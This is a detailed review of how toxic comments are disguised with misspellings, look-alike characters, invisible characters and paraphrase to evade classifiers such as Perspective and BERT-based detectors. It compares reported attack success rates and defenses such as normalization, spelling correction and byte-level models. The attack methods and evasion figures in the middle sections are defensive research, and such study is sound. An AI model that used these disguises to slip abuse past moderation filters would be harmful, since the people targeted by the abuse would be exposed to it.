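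Workers rejected over 30 percent of the sentences in which a word had letters removed or replaced with symbols. Ye and colleagues think the lost letters make it harder to connect the altered word with the original. Workers most often accepted spellings whose capitals form a second word, like "repubLIEcans", at a rate of 88.8 percent. These spellings can make a sentence more offensive because they can turn a neutral word like "republicans" into an insult.

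The workers could see the original next to the altered sentence, so they never had to recover the word unaided. They rated how likely the altered word was to be "substitutable", which the question defined as evading detection with a similar meaning or sound but a different spelling. A high rating could mean that the word was readable, that it sounded right, or that it looked likely to get past a filter, so it could not show that the sentence was still as toxic.

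### Is it as toxic as before?

Kurita and colleagues tested most directly whether readers still find altered comments toxic. They took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and collected two ratings of each original and two of each altered version, 800 in all. Nobody rated both versions of the same comment. The original received the higher average rating for 14 percent of the comments, and the difference between the versions was not significant at the 1 percent level. They concluded that the edits were unlikely to have removed the toxicity for human readers.

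That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't prove that the two versions were equally toxic. It checks for a difference, and it can miss a real one if there are few ratings or the ratings vary a lot. Both were problems here. Each version had only two raters, and different people rated the two versions, so a strict rater of the altered text could hide a real loss of toxicity.

Half of the 200 comments were also harmless to begin with, so their toxicity ratings had little room to fall. The 14 percent amounts to 28 comments. The paper doesn't report how many of those 28 were originally toxic, but if all of them were, then 28 percent of the 100 toxic comments received a lower rating after the edits.

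It also doesn't report how many altered versions received the higher rating. Suppose 14 did, half as many as received the lower one. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, would give about a 2 percent probability of a split at least this uneven in favor of the originals by chance alone, which isn't significant at the 1 percent level. Kurita and colleagues used a somewhat different test that also considers the size of each difference, but it too could miss a loss of this kind. To show that the versions were equivalent, they would have had to decide in advance how large a loss they could ignore and collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

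Gil and colleagues found that the share of sentences judged toxic fell only from 89.8 to 87.6 percent after alteration, but they used only 150 sentences, divided among toxic, altered and harmless ones. If the groups were equal, each had 50 sentences, and the test could easily have missed a drop of five percentage points. A yes-or-no question also can't detect a sentence that has become milder but is still toxic.

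Readers judged the unaltered toxic sentences not toxic about one time in ten. Some disagreement about altered text is therefore normal, and researchers should compare it with the disagreement about the originals rather than expect every reader to agree.

Shen and colleagues found clearer losses. Three of them read altered versions of 30 hateful texts for each attack and each detector, and checked whether each was still hateful and still about the same group. Excluding paraphrases, 71.4 to 100 percent passed. When DeepWordBug altered the texts only by misspelling words, 76 to 88 percent stayed as hateful as before. Texts failed mainly because the attack had changed the name of the targeted group.

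The three readers agreed well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they belonged to the team that ran the attacks, and readers who know the original text may find the altered version easier to understand. Each percentage also comes from at most 30 texts, so most could be off by about 15 points by chance.

These losses don't necessarily contradict the other two tests. Shen and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a text failed if it had lost its target, even if it was still rude. Their texts also depended heavily on the names of groups. Many toxic Wikipedia comments contain several swear words, so a reader who misses one can still understand the others.

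Kurita and colleagues added only phrases already in the comment. No one has yet tested how readers judge a comment padded with new words, such as an insult followed by a list of unrelated friendly words.

### Does a disguised swear word have less force?

A reader can recognize a disguised swear word and still react to it less strongly than to the word itself. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, measured the skin's electrical response, which increases with emotional arousal, while 24 volunteers read words aloud. The words were two very offensive swear words, their polite substitutes (such as "F-word"), two neutral words, and made-up substitutes for the neutral words ("D-word" for "drum").

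The swear words produced the strongest response, followed by their substitutes and then the neutral words. Everyone knew exactly which swear word each substitute stood for, so knowing the intended word was not enough to produce the full response.

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce offer two explanations and prefer the one in which people learn to associate the sound of a swear word, and perhaps its spelling, directly with an unpleasant feeling. If they're right, disguising an insult should weaken it even when the reader understands it. Spellings that keep the sound, like "stoopid", should weaken it less than spellings that don't. The researchers mention that people react much less to a clothing brand whose name is a swear word with two letters swapped, but they didn't test this.

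The other explanation is that a polite substitute shows that the speaker doesn't want to offend. Someone who writes "you are an idiiot" to get past a filter gives no such signal, so the misspelling should hurt about as much as the original. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce accept that the speaker's intentions play some part and couldn't rule out that they explain the whole result. Their volunteers were reading words aloud in a laboratory, where nobody was insulting them.

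In a later, direct test of a masked spelling, Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher (2022), in *The Power of Profanity*, showed 435 people a product review saying a battery had charged a phone "damn fast", "d@mn fast" or "darn fast". Readers answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Judgment | damn | d@mn | darn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the writer's feelings | 5.15 | 5.10 | 4.91 |
| Speed of charging | 5.98 | 5.66 | 5.73 |
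| Reader's own arousal | 3.99 | 3.77 | 3.73 |

The masked word made the battery seem slightly slower, but the differences in the other two rows were small enough to be chance. Lafreniere and colleagues had expected masking to make the writer's feelings seem weaker, and it didn't. This is some evidence that replacing a letter with a symbol leaves the emotional message mostly intact. But "damn" is a mild word, and this review used it as praise. Masking might have a different effect on the force of an insult aimed at the reader.

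Researchers who study abuse often mask swear words in their papers. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey of 150 publications, recommends a standard way to do this, partly to protect readers. Researchers who mask words for this reason assume that masking softens them, while those who study attacks usually assume that an altered word is as toxic as the original. Both could be right, because someone reading a research paper knows that the author is not insulting them.

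### Correcting the success rate

A success rate should count only the texts that are still toxic. Suppose that an attack alters 100 toxic comments and 90 of them get past the classifier, but readers find only 70 of those 90 still toxic. The reported success rate is 90 percent and the real one is 70 percent:

corrected success rate = share of texts that got through × share of those that are still toxic = 90/100 × 70/90 = 70/100

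Readers have to judge the texts that got past the classifier, not a sample of all altered texts. An edit that destroys an insult is especially likely to lower its toxicity score, so harmless texts tend to be overrepresented among the apparent successes. Suppose 50 of 100 altered comments get past the classifier, and 20 of the 100 are no longer toxic. If readers judged a random sample of the 100, they would find about 80 percent still toxic, and the corrected success rate would seem to be 40 percent. But if all 20 harmless comments were among the 50 that got through, the real rate is 30 percent.

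Shen and colleagues published both figures needed for this correction. Their percentages imply that they judged only successful attacks. In the table, the number before each arrow is the reported success rate, and the number after it is that rate multiplied by the share of texts that were still as hateful as the originals.

| Attack | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% → 59% | 73% → 64% | 76% → 61% |
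| TextBugger | 85% → 72% | 83% → 74% | 78% → 78% |
| PWWS | 93% → 67% | 90% → 75% | 88% → 68% |
| TextFooler | 97% → 71% | 97% → 90% | 98% → 84% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 85% → 81% | 96% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| LLM paraphrase | 82% → 29% | 94% → 42% | 83% → 33% |

The corrected figures are rough because so few texts were judged, but they change which attack looks best. On Perspective, TextFooler's reported success rate was higher when it could change the names of groups, but its corrected rate was higher when it couldn't. Paraphrasing looked about as effective as the other attacks, but well under half of the attempts produced a text that was both undetected and equally hateful.

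A lower success rate for the attacker doesn't mean the classifier is much safer. In the first example, the classifier caught 10 of the altered comments. If all 10 were still toxic, the altered set contained 80 toxic comments, and the classifier missed 70 of them, or 88 percent, which is only slightly better than the uncorrected 90 percent. The 88 percent is the classifier's miss rate on comments that are still toxic, whereas the attacker's 70 percent success rate also counts comments that are no longer toxic as failed attempts.

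The other reader tests don't allow the same correction. Gil and colleagues had people judge texts from a different version of their attack. Kurita and colleagues had people judge altered comments whether or not a classifier had missed them. The other two teams didn't ask readers about toxicity.

### Readers with dyslexia, second-language readers and screen-reader users

Most of these results come from fluent readers of English. Kurita et al. used native speakers, while Le et al. and Ye et al. recruited crowd workers in North America.

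Some evidence suggests that children with dyslexia also tolerate swapped letters. In *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2024) tracked children's eye movements and altered the next word in a sentence just before they looked at it. The dyslexic children got more help from a preview with swapped letters ("enarly" for "nearly") than from one with replaced letters ("acarly"), so they were using the letters even when the order was wrong. But the word had its normal spelling by the time they looked directly at it, so the experiment can't show how well they would read a misspelled insult.

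People reading in a second language may react less strongly to an insult even when it is spelled normally. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce cite an experiment in which Turkish speakers had stronger skin responses to taboo words in Turkish than in English. Altering the spelling could weaken the reaction further if the reader doesn't know the word well enough to recognize it. The reader tests on altered abuse don't include separate results for second-language readers.

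They give none for people who use screen readers either. A screen reader converts the characters stored in a text into speech, so edits that are invisible on the screen may change what the listener hears. It might mispronounce or skip a word that contains a Cyrillic letter, even though the word looks normal. "Stoopid" would probably sound like the original insult, while a word with digits or symbols might come out as nonsense.

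## Restoring the original spelling before classification

People easily read "idoit" as "idiot", and a program can try to make the same correction before a classifier scores the text. Researchers call this normalization. Its main advantage is that the classifier doesn't have to change. A site can put a normalizer in front of a service like Perspective, which it can't retrain, and when a new disguise becomes popular, an engineer only has to add a rule. However, the normalizer may also change text that nobody disguised.

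### One sentence, six steps

Suppose someone disguises the sentence "You are a silly lazy old clown and an idiot" in six places. A normalizer could undo the changes in the order shown in the table, where □ stands for an invisible character.

| Step | Change in the example | Possible damage to harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a Unicode compatibility form | bold "𝐘𝐨𝐮" → "You" | "x²" → "x2" |
| Remove invisible characters | "cl□own" → "clown" | one combined emoji → two separate ones |
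| Map look-alikes | "lаzy" with a Cyrillic "а" → "lazy" | Russian "сор" (litter) → "cop" |
| Shorten repeated letters | "oooold" → "old" | "good" → "god" |
| Divide the text into words | "asilly" → "a silly" | the town of Dumbarton → "dumb art on" |
| Correct spelling in context | "idoit" → "idiot" | the surname Morin → "moron" |

Unicode defines four normalization forms, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as procedures for combining or decomposing sequences of characters. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and normalization makes the two versions identical. The two compatibility forms also replace stylistic variants, such as bold letters, with ordinary ones. None of the four turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because these are different letters, so reversing that substitution requires a separate table of look-alikes.

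Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters from joining, and another links a woman and a microscope to form the woman scientist emoji. A program can protect most Russian text by converting Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones, but it will miss words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

Reducing every run of repeated letters to one letter turns "good" into "god", while reducing runs to two letters leaves misspellings such as "oold" for the spelling corrector to fix. The order of the steps matters because the spelling corrector can't look up "lаzy" until the Cyrillic letter is replaced with a Latin one, and a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones.

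### Searching for known insults

*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes an early defense for Perspective that restored only the toxic terms in a comment. The program searched for approximate matches to a list of these terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, repeated letters, and extra spaces or punctuation. It replaced each match with the standard spelling and sent the result to Perspective.

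The test used 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, with 1,000 moderately disguised and 1,000 heavily disguised versions of each. The table compares average toxicity scores.

| Result | Moderate disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that averaged below 0.5 without the defense | 18 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Comments restored to within 0.03 of their original score | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
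| Largest drop that remained after restoration | 0.15 | 0.26 |

With the defense, every comment's average score stayed above 0.7, even at the heavy setting. But the conditions were close to ideal. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built their list of 23 terms by scoring the words in those same 24 comments, so no insult was missing from it. The matching program was also designed to undo the kinds of disguise they tested. They left swapped letters for later work, along with groups of symbols that together resemble one letter. They didn't run the program on ordinary harmless comments, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

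Perspective gave high scores to negated insults, so a second filter deleted phrases such as "not idiots". This lowered the score for "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" from 0.86 to 0.25, but left an incomplete sentence.

Restoring the text nearly doubled the processing time. Some of that delay probably came from sending each comment to two separate web services.

### Rules for whole texts

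In 2022, two groups that included Meta researchers published normalizers that apply rules to the whole text. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) tested one of them on five RoBERTa hate speech classifiers. Earlier researchers had trained these classifiers on examples that people wrote to fool such models, but simple character edits still caused large drops in their scores. The table gives the five classifiers' average score out of 100.

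| Change to the text | Without normalizer | With normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Accented and look-alike letters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Extra spaces between characters | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard symbols used as letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Words split in two | 57.2 | 57.5 |
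| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The normalizer almost fully undid changes that have only one sensible reading, such as a letter in a decorative font. Punctuation is harder because it also has ordinary uses. The normalizer counts the marks inside each word and leaves the word alone if there are only a few or if it looks like a web address. Otherwise it replaces the marks with spaces and joins the single letters. It turns "I.d.i.o.t" into "idiot", but may leave a word with one dot unchanged. Single dots caused some of the largest drops in score in the 2017 tests of Perspective.

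The paper lists keyboard symbols among the changes the normalizer can undo, but the normalizer leaves the paper's own example, "Th!s is @ugmented tex7", as it is, and the scores in the table barely change. A separate rule restores censored words from a list of toxic terms, turning "i***t" into "idiot". "Input" and "inept" also fit that pattern, but people have little reason to censor them.

The normalizer processed about 77 texts per second (13 milliseconds each) on a server without a graphics processor. At that speed, about 75 such servers could keep up with the 500 million requests a day that Perspective received at its peak.

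Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write hateful texts that would get past the system. The specialists worked first from their own experience and then with access to the normalizer's code. On their 98 texts, the normalizer raised the classifiers' average score only from 39.5 to 41.3, mainly because the specialists used many typos and keyboard symbols. In their introduction, Bitton and colleagues call the gains against such attackers sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with an improvement of 1.8 points.

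The other group's paper, *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022), studies Facebook posts that beg for likes and shares, not abuse. One of its rules removes a symbol that alternates with the letters of a word, as in "t-e-x-t". The other replaces look-alikes with the letters they resemble, including 38 combinations of symbols that together look like a letter. The table gives the AUC on text in which a program altered every word longer than two characters.

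| Classifier | Unaltered | Altered | Altered, with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| fastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |

The rules recovered about three quarters of the loss for fastText but only about a third for BERT. They did not correct typos or randomly placed spaces, which fastText probably handled better because some of its character n-grams remained intact. The rules changed AUC by no more than 0.002 on unaltered posts.

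Bhalerao and colleagues also designed word representations that assign similar numbers to similar spellings. In the abstract, they compare this method favorably with fastText, but in that comparison only the new method used the two rules. When both methods used the rules, fastText did better on both altered and unaltered posts.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) added similar rules to a Polish safety classifier and tested it on 520 harmful requests disguised in six ways. On average, the disguises changed 8.7 percent of the classifier's predictions, and the rules reduced this to 3.0 percent. The rules completely undid look-alike characters. Combining several disguises changed 12.4 percent of predictions without the rules and 7.8 percent with them.

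Górski and colleagues call the test partly a closed loop because their rules reversed edits they had made themselves. Every request was harmful, so the test also couldn't measure false alarms.

### What each layer stops

Le and colleagues used cleaning software with three layers against ANTHRO and three other attacks. The last layer was a neural spelling corrector called NeuSpell. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over their three datasets, as they added the layers one at a time. BERT has no separate figures for removing accents because the version they used does this automatically.

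| Attack and classifier | No added layers | Accents removed | Look-alikes also mapped | Spelling also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER on RoBERTa | 100% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| VIPER on BERT | 7% | | 6% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug on RoBERTa | 44% | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepWordBug on BERT | 58% | | 4% | 2% |
| TextBugger on RoBERTa | 79% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| TextBugger on BERT | 83% | | 81% | 69% |
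| ANTHRO on RoBERTa | 85% | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| ANTHRO on BERT | 75% | | 75% | 63% |

VIPER's accented letters fooled RoBERTa on 99 to 100 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, but BERT on at most 13 percent. Most of that gap comes from preprocessing, since the attack became nearly as weak against RoBERTa as against BERT once a program removed the accents. Replacing look-alike characters with the originals likewise stopped almost all of DeepWordBug's attacks. A high success rate against an unprotected classifier can therefore mean very little if a short table of character replacements can undo the attack.

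TextBugger and ANTHRO rely more on misspellings, which a fixed lookup table cannot reverse. With all three layers in place, TextBugger still succeeded 66 percent of the time and ANTHRO 74 percent, averaged over both classifiers. The spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points but ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Le and colleagues explain that correctors learn from lists of common misspellings or from rule-generated errors. ANTHRO's misspellings come from real users and vary more.

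The spelling corrector may also have done some harm. VIPER's success rate against BERT rose from 6 to 11 percent with the corrector in place, perhaps because it changed some words into the wrong ones.

### Which misspellings can a corrector fix?

Ye and colleagues tested four correction tools on NoisyHate, their set of toxic sentences that each contain one altered word. The table gives the share of altered words that each tool restored.

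| Type of change | NeuSpell | Bing | pyspellchecker | Google suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 29% | 41% | 54% | 70% |
| Missing letters | 55% | 53% | 48% | 75% |
| Symbols or digits used as letters | 45% | 43% | 81% | 32% |
| Random capitals | 87% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Capitals that spell a second word | 93% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| **All types** | 58% | 63% | 73% | 76% |

The high figures for changes in capitalization are misleading. Ye and colleagues converted each tool's output to lowercase before checking it, so a tool that left "sTuPId" unchanged was counted as correct. No tool did well on all three of the other types of change.

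Pyspellchecker, a simple program that looks at one word at a time, came second overall. For a misspelled word w, it considers dictionary words c within a set edit distance and chooses the one with the highest value of

P(c) × P(w | c).

The program ranks each possible correction c of a typed word w by how common c is and how likely someone is to type w when they mean c. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did well because it always offers its best guess, even an improbable one, while the other tools are more cautious. This helps on a test where every sentence contains a disguised word, but on ordinary comments it would change many unfamiliar names and slang words.

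These results also help explain why search attacks get through. Suppose a corrector restores 58 percent of altered spellings, as NeuSpell did, and an attacker tries five spellings of an insult. If the tries are independent, the corrector has a 0.58⁵, or about 7 percent, chance of restoring all five, so the attacker has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one that it misses. Real tries are not independent, because a corrector that misses one repeated letter will probably miss others. An uncorrected spelling may also fail to fool the classifier. But a tool that fixes most misspellings can still be a weak defense against an attacker who can see whether each try worked.

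### Restoring text with language models

A language model can use the rest of the sentence to decide what a word means. In the Chinese method by Ma and colleagues, which looks for characters that sound like words on a toxic list, sound alone produces many false matches. The word for "clean" (gānjìng), for example, matches the one for "troll" (gàngjīng). A language model therefore checks each match as follows:

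1. It calculates the probability of the sentence as written, P(X), and of the sentence with the toxic word substituted, P(X′).
2. If log P(X′) − log P(X) is above zero for any match, the program makes the substitution with the largest difference.
3. It recalculates the probabilities for the remaining matches, because the sentence has changed, and stops when no substitution makes the sentence more probable.

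Ma and colleagues report F1 scores up to 71 percent higher than the best competing method's. The competing methods included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Chinese spelling correctors. The scoring penalized changes to undisguised characters.

The check takes time, since a sentence with ten matches can require up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 comparisons. It can also choose a toxic reading of a harmless sentence because that reading is more probable, or miss a real insult because a model trained mostly on polite text may assign it a low probability.

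The more general approach is to have a language model rewrite the whole text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models to do this on disguised but neutral Korean sentences, which raised the overlap between the models' output and the original text from 8–15 out of 100 to 34–40. That was below GPT-4.1's best score and less than half of what native speakers achieved. On the 144 real reviews, the fine-tuned models scored only 22 to 31. These scores cover whole sentences, so they don't measure how often a model would restore the one word that makes a comment abusive.

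Models may also refuse the task. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking a model to restore text in which a program had masked some words. With early prompts, the model sometimes changed intact words or refused to restore text it treated as inappropriate. The researchers improved its compliance by telling it to recover the text without answering or judging it, and by adding examples. Refusals would especially hinder moderation, because models are most likely to refuse to write out the worst comments.

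Running a large model on every message is also expensive. *ReCAST* (2026), a system for classifying risky text messages, uses one only during training. The large model marks the disguised passages, labels the type of disguise and supplies the restored text. A small model learns from these annotations and then trains further on classification. In use, the small model classifies the original message directly, without the delay of a separate restoration step. Kurita and colleagues had earlier trained a network, called a denoising autoencoder, to repair the numbers that represent disguised words.

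### When a correction adds or removes an insult

Some disguises can't be undone reliably because the altered word is also a real one. "Duck" often stands for a swear word, partly because phone keyboards make that substitution automatically. An ordinary spelling corrector leaves "duck" unchanged and misses the swear word. A program that always replaces it will put an obscenity into comments about birds and into "thank you, duck", where "duck" is a friendly form of address used in parts of England. Edit distance doesn't help, since a short word can have many neighbors. Bhalerao and colleagues list 26 dictionary words one letter away from "like".

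Correction can also remove an insult. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that converting "democRATs" to lowercase may make it less toxic. A site could score both the posted text and the restored version and keep the higher score. That would preserve any insult the classifier detected in the capitals, but a wrong correction could then only raise a comment's score. None of these studies tested this approach.

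False corrections are most likely in names, dialects and other languages, because many of their words are missing from the vocabulary of a program built for standard English. Removing accents turns Morón, a city in Argentina, into "Moron". If a person's surname is one letter away from an insult, the program could change it to the insult and cause their comments to be flagged repeatedly, with little effect on the average false alarm rate.

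The available measurements mostly do not capture this kind of harm. In tests by Bitton and colleagues and by Bhalerao and colleagues, unaltered text scored almost the same with and without the rules. This is good evidence that simple rules do little damage to ordinary English, but neither group reported separate results for names, dialects or mixed-language comments.

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only ten disguised examples. For two kinds of disguise, the share of toxic texts it detected rose from under 60 percent to over 98 percent. But the share of normal Chinese texts it wrongly called toxic rose from 2 percent to over 30 percent. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still didn't understand the disguised text. The model was classifying texts rather than restoring their spelling,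 but a restorer that too readily reads disguised insults into normal text would produce similar errors.

Catching more disguised abuse can leave a site worse off if the model also flags many more harmless comments. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are disguised abuse. A model that flags 60 percent of the abusive comments and 2 percent of the harmless ones flags 30 abusive comments and 19 harmless ones. If those rates rise to 98 and 30 percent, it flags 49 abusive comments and 285 harmless ones. Moderators would then have to read almost seven times as many comments to find 19 more abusive ones.

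Even an accurate correction can do harm, depending on who uses it. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that some people disguise their words to protect themselves from surveillance, for example under repressive governments, and censors could use the same program that helps moderators detect insults to recover political messages.

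## Classifiers that read characters or bytes

A classifier that reads characters or bytes scores the altered spelling directly, so it doesn't need a normalizer to infer the intended word. It can recognize a disguised insult if enough of the usual letter sequence remains or if it was trained on similar disguises.

### How much of a word remains

The simplest classifiers of this kind count character n-grams, which are short runs of characters. The table shows how many runs of "stupid" remain after a writer swaps two letters or replaces one. For runs of two or more characters, the counts include runs that contain the space before or after the word.

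| Length of run | Runs in "stupid" | Left in "stpuid" | Left in "stup1d" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **All** | 28 | 12 | 16 |

The two edits differ more than the totals suggest, because long runs are much better evidence than short ones. Few common words other than "stupid" contain "stup", so that run still points to the insult in "stup1d". The longest runs left in "stpuid" are "st" at the start of the word and "id" at the end, which also occur in "still" and "paid". This may be why letter swaps still lowered the scores of the character-based classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested.

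### Characters and words on real comments

Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, compared the two units on nearly a million online comments. They used runs of one to five words in one version of each classifier and runs of one to five characters in the other. In their best method, the program first calculates a value for each run:

log(average count in abusive comments / average count in other comments)

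A run that is equally common in abusive and ordinary text gets a value of 0, and one that is four times as common in abusive text gets about 1.4. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then learns how much weight to give each value. The second method trains one neural network to predict abusive text and another to predict ordinary text, then checks which network assigns a new comment the higher probability.

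| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratios, words | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Log ratios, characters | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Neural networks, words | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Neural networks, characters | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

With log ratios, the character version caught 72 percent of the abuse instead of 60 percent, with almost no loss of precision. When Mehdad and Tetreault read the comments on which the two versions disagreed, they found that characters helped most with disguised words, such as mixtures of letters and digits. Both versions missed some abuse that was subtle or used rare words.

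This is useful evidence because people had typed these disguises themselves. However, some of the labels came from software that looks for abusive patterns in text, which could have favored a classifier that also relies on character patterns. Mehdad and Tetreault also expect the advantage to shrink on sites with little moderation, where writers have less reason to disguise anything.

They report that their character method beat the best earlier system, which combined many kinds of evidence, on AUC (0.92 to 0.91) but had a slightly lower F1 (0.77 to 0.78). Combining word and character evidence worked better than either alone and raised F1 to 0.79.

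### Why a character model can miss a new disguise

A neural network that reads only characters can do worse than one that reads words. In *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018) trained both kinds on about 16,000 tweets labeled racist, sexist or neither. The word network had an average F1 of 0.780 and the character network 0.724, mostly because the character network had lower recall. The word network started with pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word. The character network had to learn how letters form words from the tweets alone, which probably explains much of the gap.

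Adding counts of character n-grams to the word network raised its F1 to 0.792. Mishra and colleagues then added a second network to handle unknown words. It learns to predict a known word's vector by reading the word character by character, so it can produce a vector for a spelling it has never seen. For "w0m3n", which was not in the training data, it produced a vector close to those for "woman" and "women".

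This second network raised F1 by only 0.002 on the tweets and about 0.001 on Wikipedia comments. Mishra and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia comments contain fewer disguised words and that the larger Wikipedia training sets leave fewer words unknown. About 14 percent of the distinct words in the Wikipedia comments were missing from an English dictionary, compared with 32 percent in the tweets.

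The second network accepts only lowercase English letters and digits, so it has no input for an asterisk or a Cyrillic letter. A byte model accepts both, but it may still misread a character that stands in for a letter. Although "1" looks like "i" to people, a network receives them as two unrelated lists of numbers. It can learn that they are interchangeable only from training examples in which they appear in the same places. If a substitution never occurred in training, the model may treat it as harmless. This is one reason character models can resist random noise and still fail against a search attack.

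### Adding letters and sounds to a word model

*SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) adds spelling and pronunciation information to a BERT-based classifier, but only for one word in each message. It picks the word with the strongest sentiment. If no word stands out, it picks one that resembles a known hate term, or a random word if there is none. One small network reads the chosen word's letters and another reads its predicted pronunciation. Two more networks read the words before and after it.

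The attack program changed one word in each tweet, hateful or ordinary, by swapping, deleting or replacing a letter, without querying the classifier. The table gives F1 averaged over both classes.

| Messages altered | SWE2 | SWE2 without letters and sounds | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.927 |
| Half | 0.934 | 0.923 | 0.887 |
| All | 0.902 | not reported | 0.783 |

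SWE2 clearly held up better than the best competing model, a CNN+GRU. The middle column suggests that this robustness came mostly from the words around the target word, not from its letters and sounds. Without the letters and sounds, the classifier doesn't read the target word at all, so an attack on that word hardly affects it. Adding them raised F1 by 0.030 on unaltered messages but by only 0.011 when half were altered.

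Those surrounding words may also have been unusually informative. Most of the ordinary messages were random tweets, and Mou and colleagues had removed any that contained hate keywords or negative sentiment. A moderation system also has to classify an angry complaint as harmless, which is much harder than telling hate speech from tweets with no negative sentiment.

Le and colleagues built SoundCNN, a neural network that reads only the sound code of each word, as a defense against their own attack, ANTHRO. "Stupid" and "stuupid" both have the code ST130, so the network receives the same input for both. ANTHRO succeeded against SoundCNN only 2 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 71 to 82 percent against BERT.

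This resistance follows largely from the design, because ANTHRO replaces words only with spellings that have the same sound code. The combined attack can also use TextBugger's typos, which often change the code. "Sutpid", for example, has the code SU313. The combined attack succeeded 86 percent of the time on toxic comments and 92 percent on cyberbullying, slightly more often than against BERT (82 and 88 percent).

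Ignoring spelling also makes some ordinary words ambiguous. "Stopped" and "stupid" both have the code ST130, so SoundCNN can distinguish them only by the other words in the comment.

### How Jigsaw's byte-level model works

Jigsaw's 2022 model for Perspective has no list of words or subwords. A single byte carries little meaning, however, so the first part of the model learns to group bytes into something like subwords. Lees and colleagues describe the process, which uses a design called Charformer:

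1. The model replaces each byte with a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smaller version and 768 in the larger. A filter then blends each vector with those of its neighbors.
2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four bytes, and merges the vectors in each block into one.
3. It gives every block a score. Each position in the text now has four scores, one for each size of block that covers it.
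4. A function called softmax turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a block is e^(its score), divided by the sum of e^(score) for all four blocks.
5. The model multiplies each block's vector by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one mixed vector for each position.
6. It averages neighboring positions in pairs, which halves the length of the sequence.
7. A transformer, the type of network used in BERT, processes the shortened sequence, and a final layer computes the toxicity score.

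The table works through steps 2 to 4 for the letter "o" in a text that consists only of "idiot". The scores are invented.

| Block size | How the text divides | Block with "o" | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i, d, i, o, t | o | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | id, io, t | io | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | idi, ot | ot | 2 | 0.53 |
| 4 | idio, t | idio | 1 | 0.20 |

This model mixes all four divisions, and training adjusts the scores so that more useful blocks get more weight. An ordinary subword tokenizer fixes one division before training. An extra letter still shifts the boundaries of the blocks after it, so "idiiot" divides into "idi" and "iot" at size three, but the blending in step 1 makes the exact boundaries matter less.

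Jigsaw built two versions of its byte-level model, one with 102 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 268 million. Doing without a vocabulary saves many parameters. Jigsaw's multilingual BERT model, customized for comments, has 235 million parameters, and about 154 million of them are the vectors for its 200,000 vocabulary entries. The smaller byte-level model needs only about 131,000 parameters to represent all 256 bytes.

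Jigsaw pretrained the model on equal parts multilingual web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, including some that websites had sent to Perspective. The model learned to fill in hidden stretches that averaged 20 bytes and made up 15 percent of each text. Pretraining took three to four days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Jigsaw then trained the model on 38 million labeled comments, most of them in English.

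### The test on disguised comments

Lees and colleagues tested the smaller model on disguised English text from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. They used a program that gave each letter the same chance of being replaced, and they raised that chance from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10 points. The program picked each replacement at random from a handmade list of digits, symbols and strings that resemble the letter. It could also delete a vowel or turn it into an asterisk. None of the models had trained on text altered by this program.

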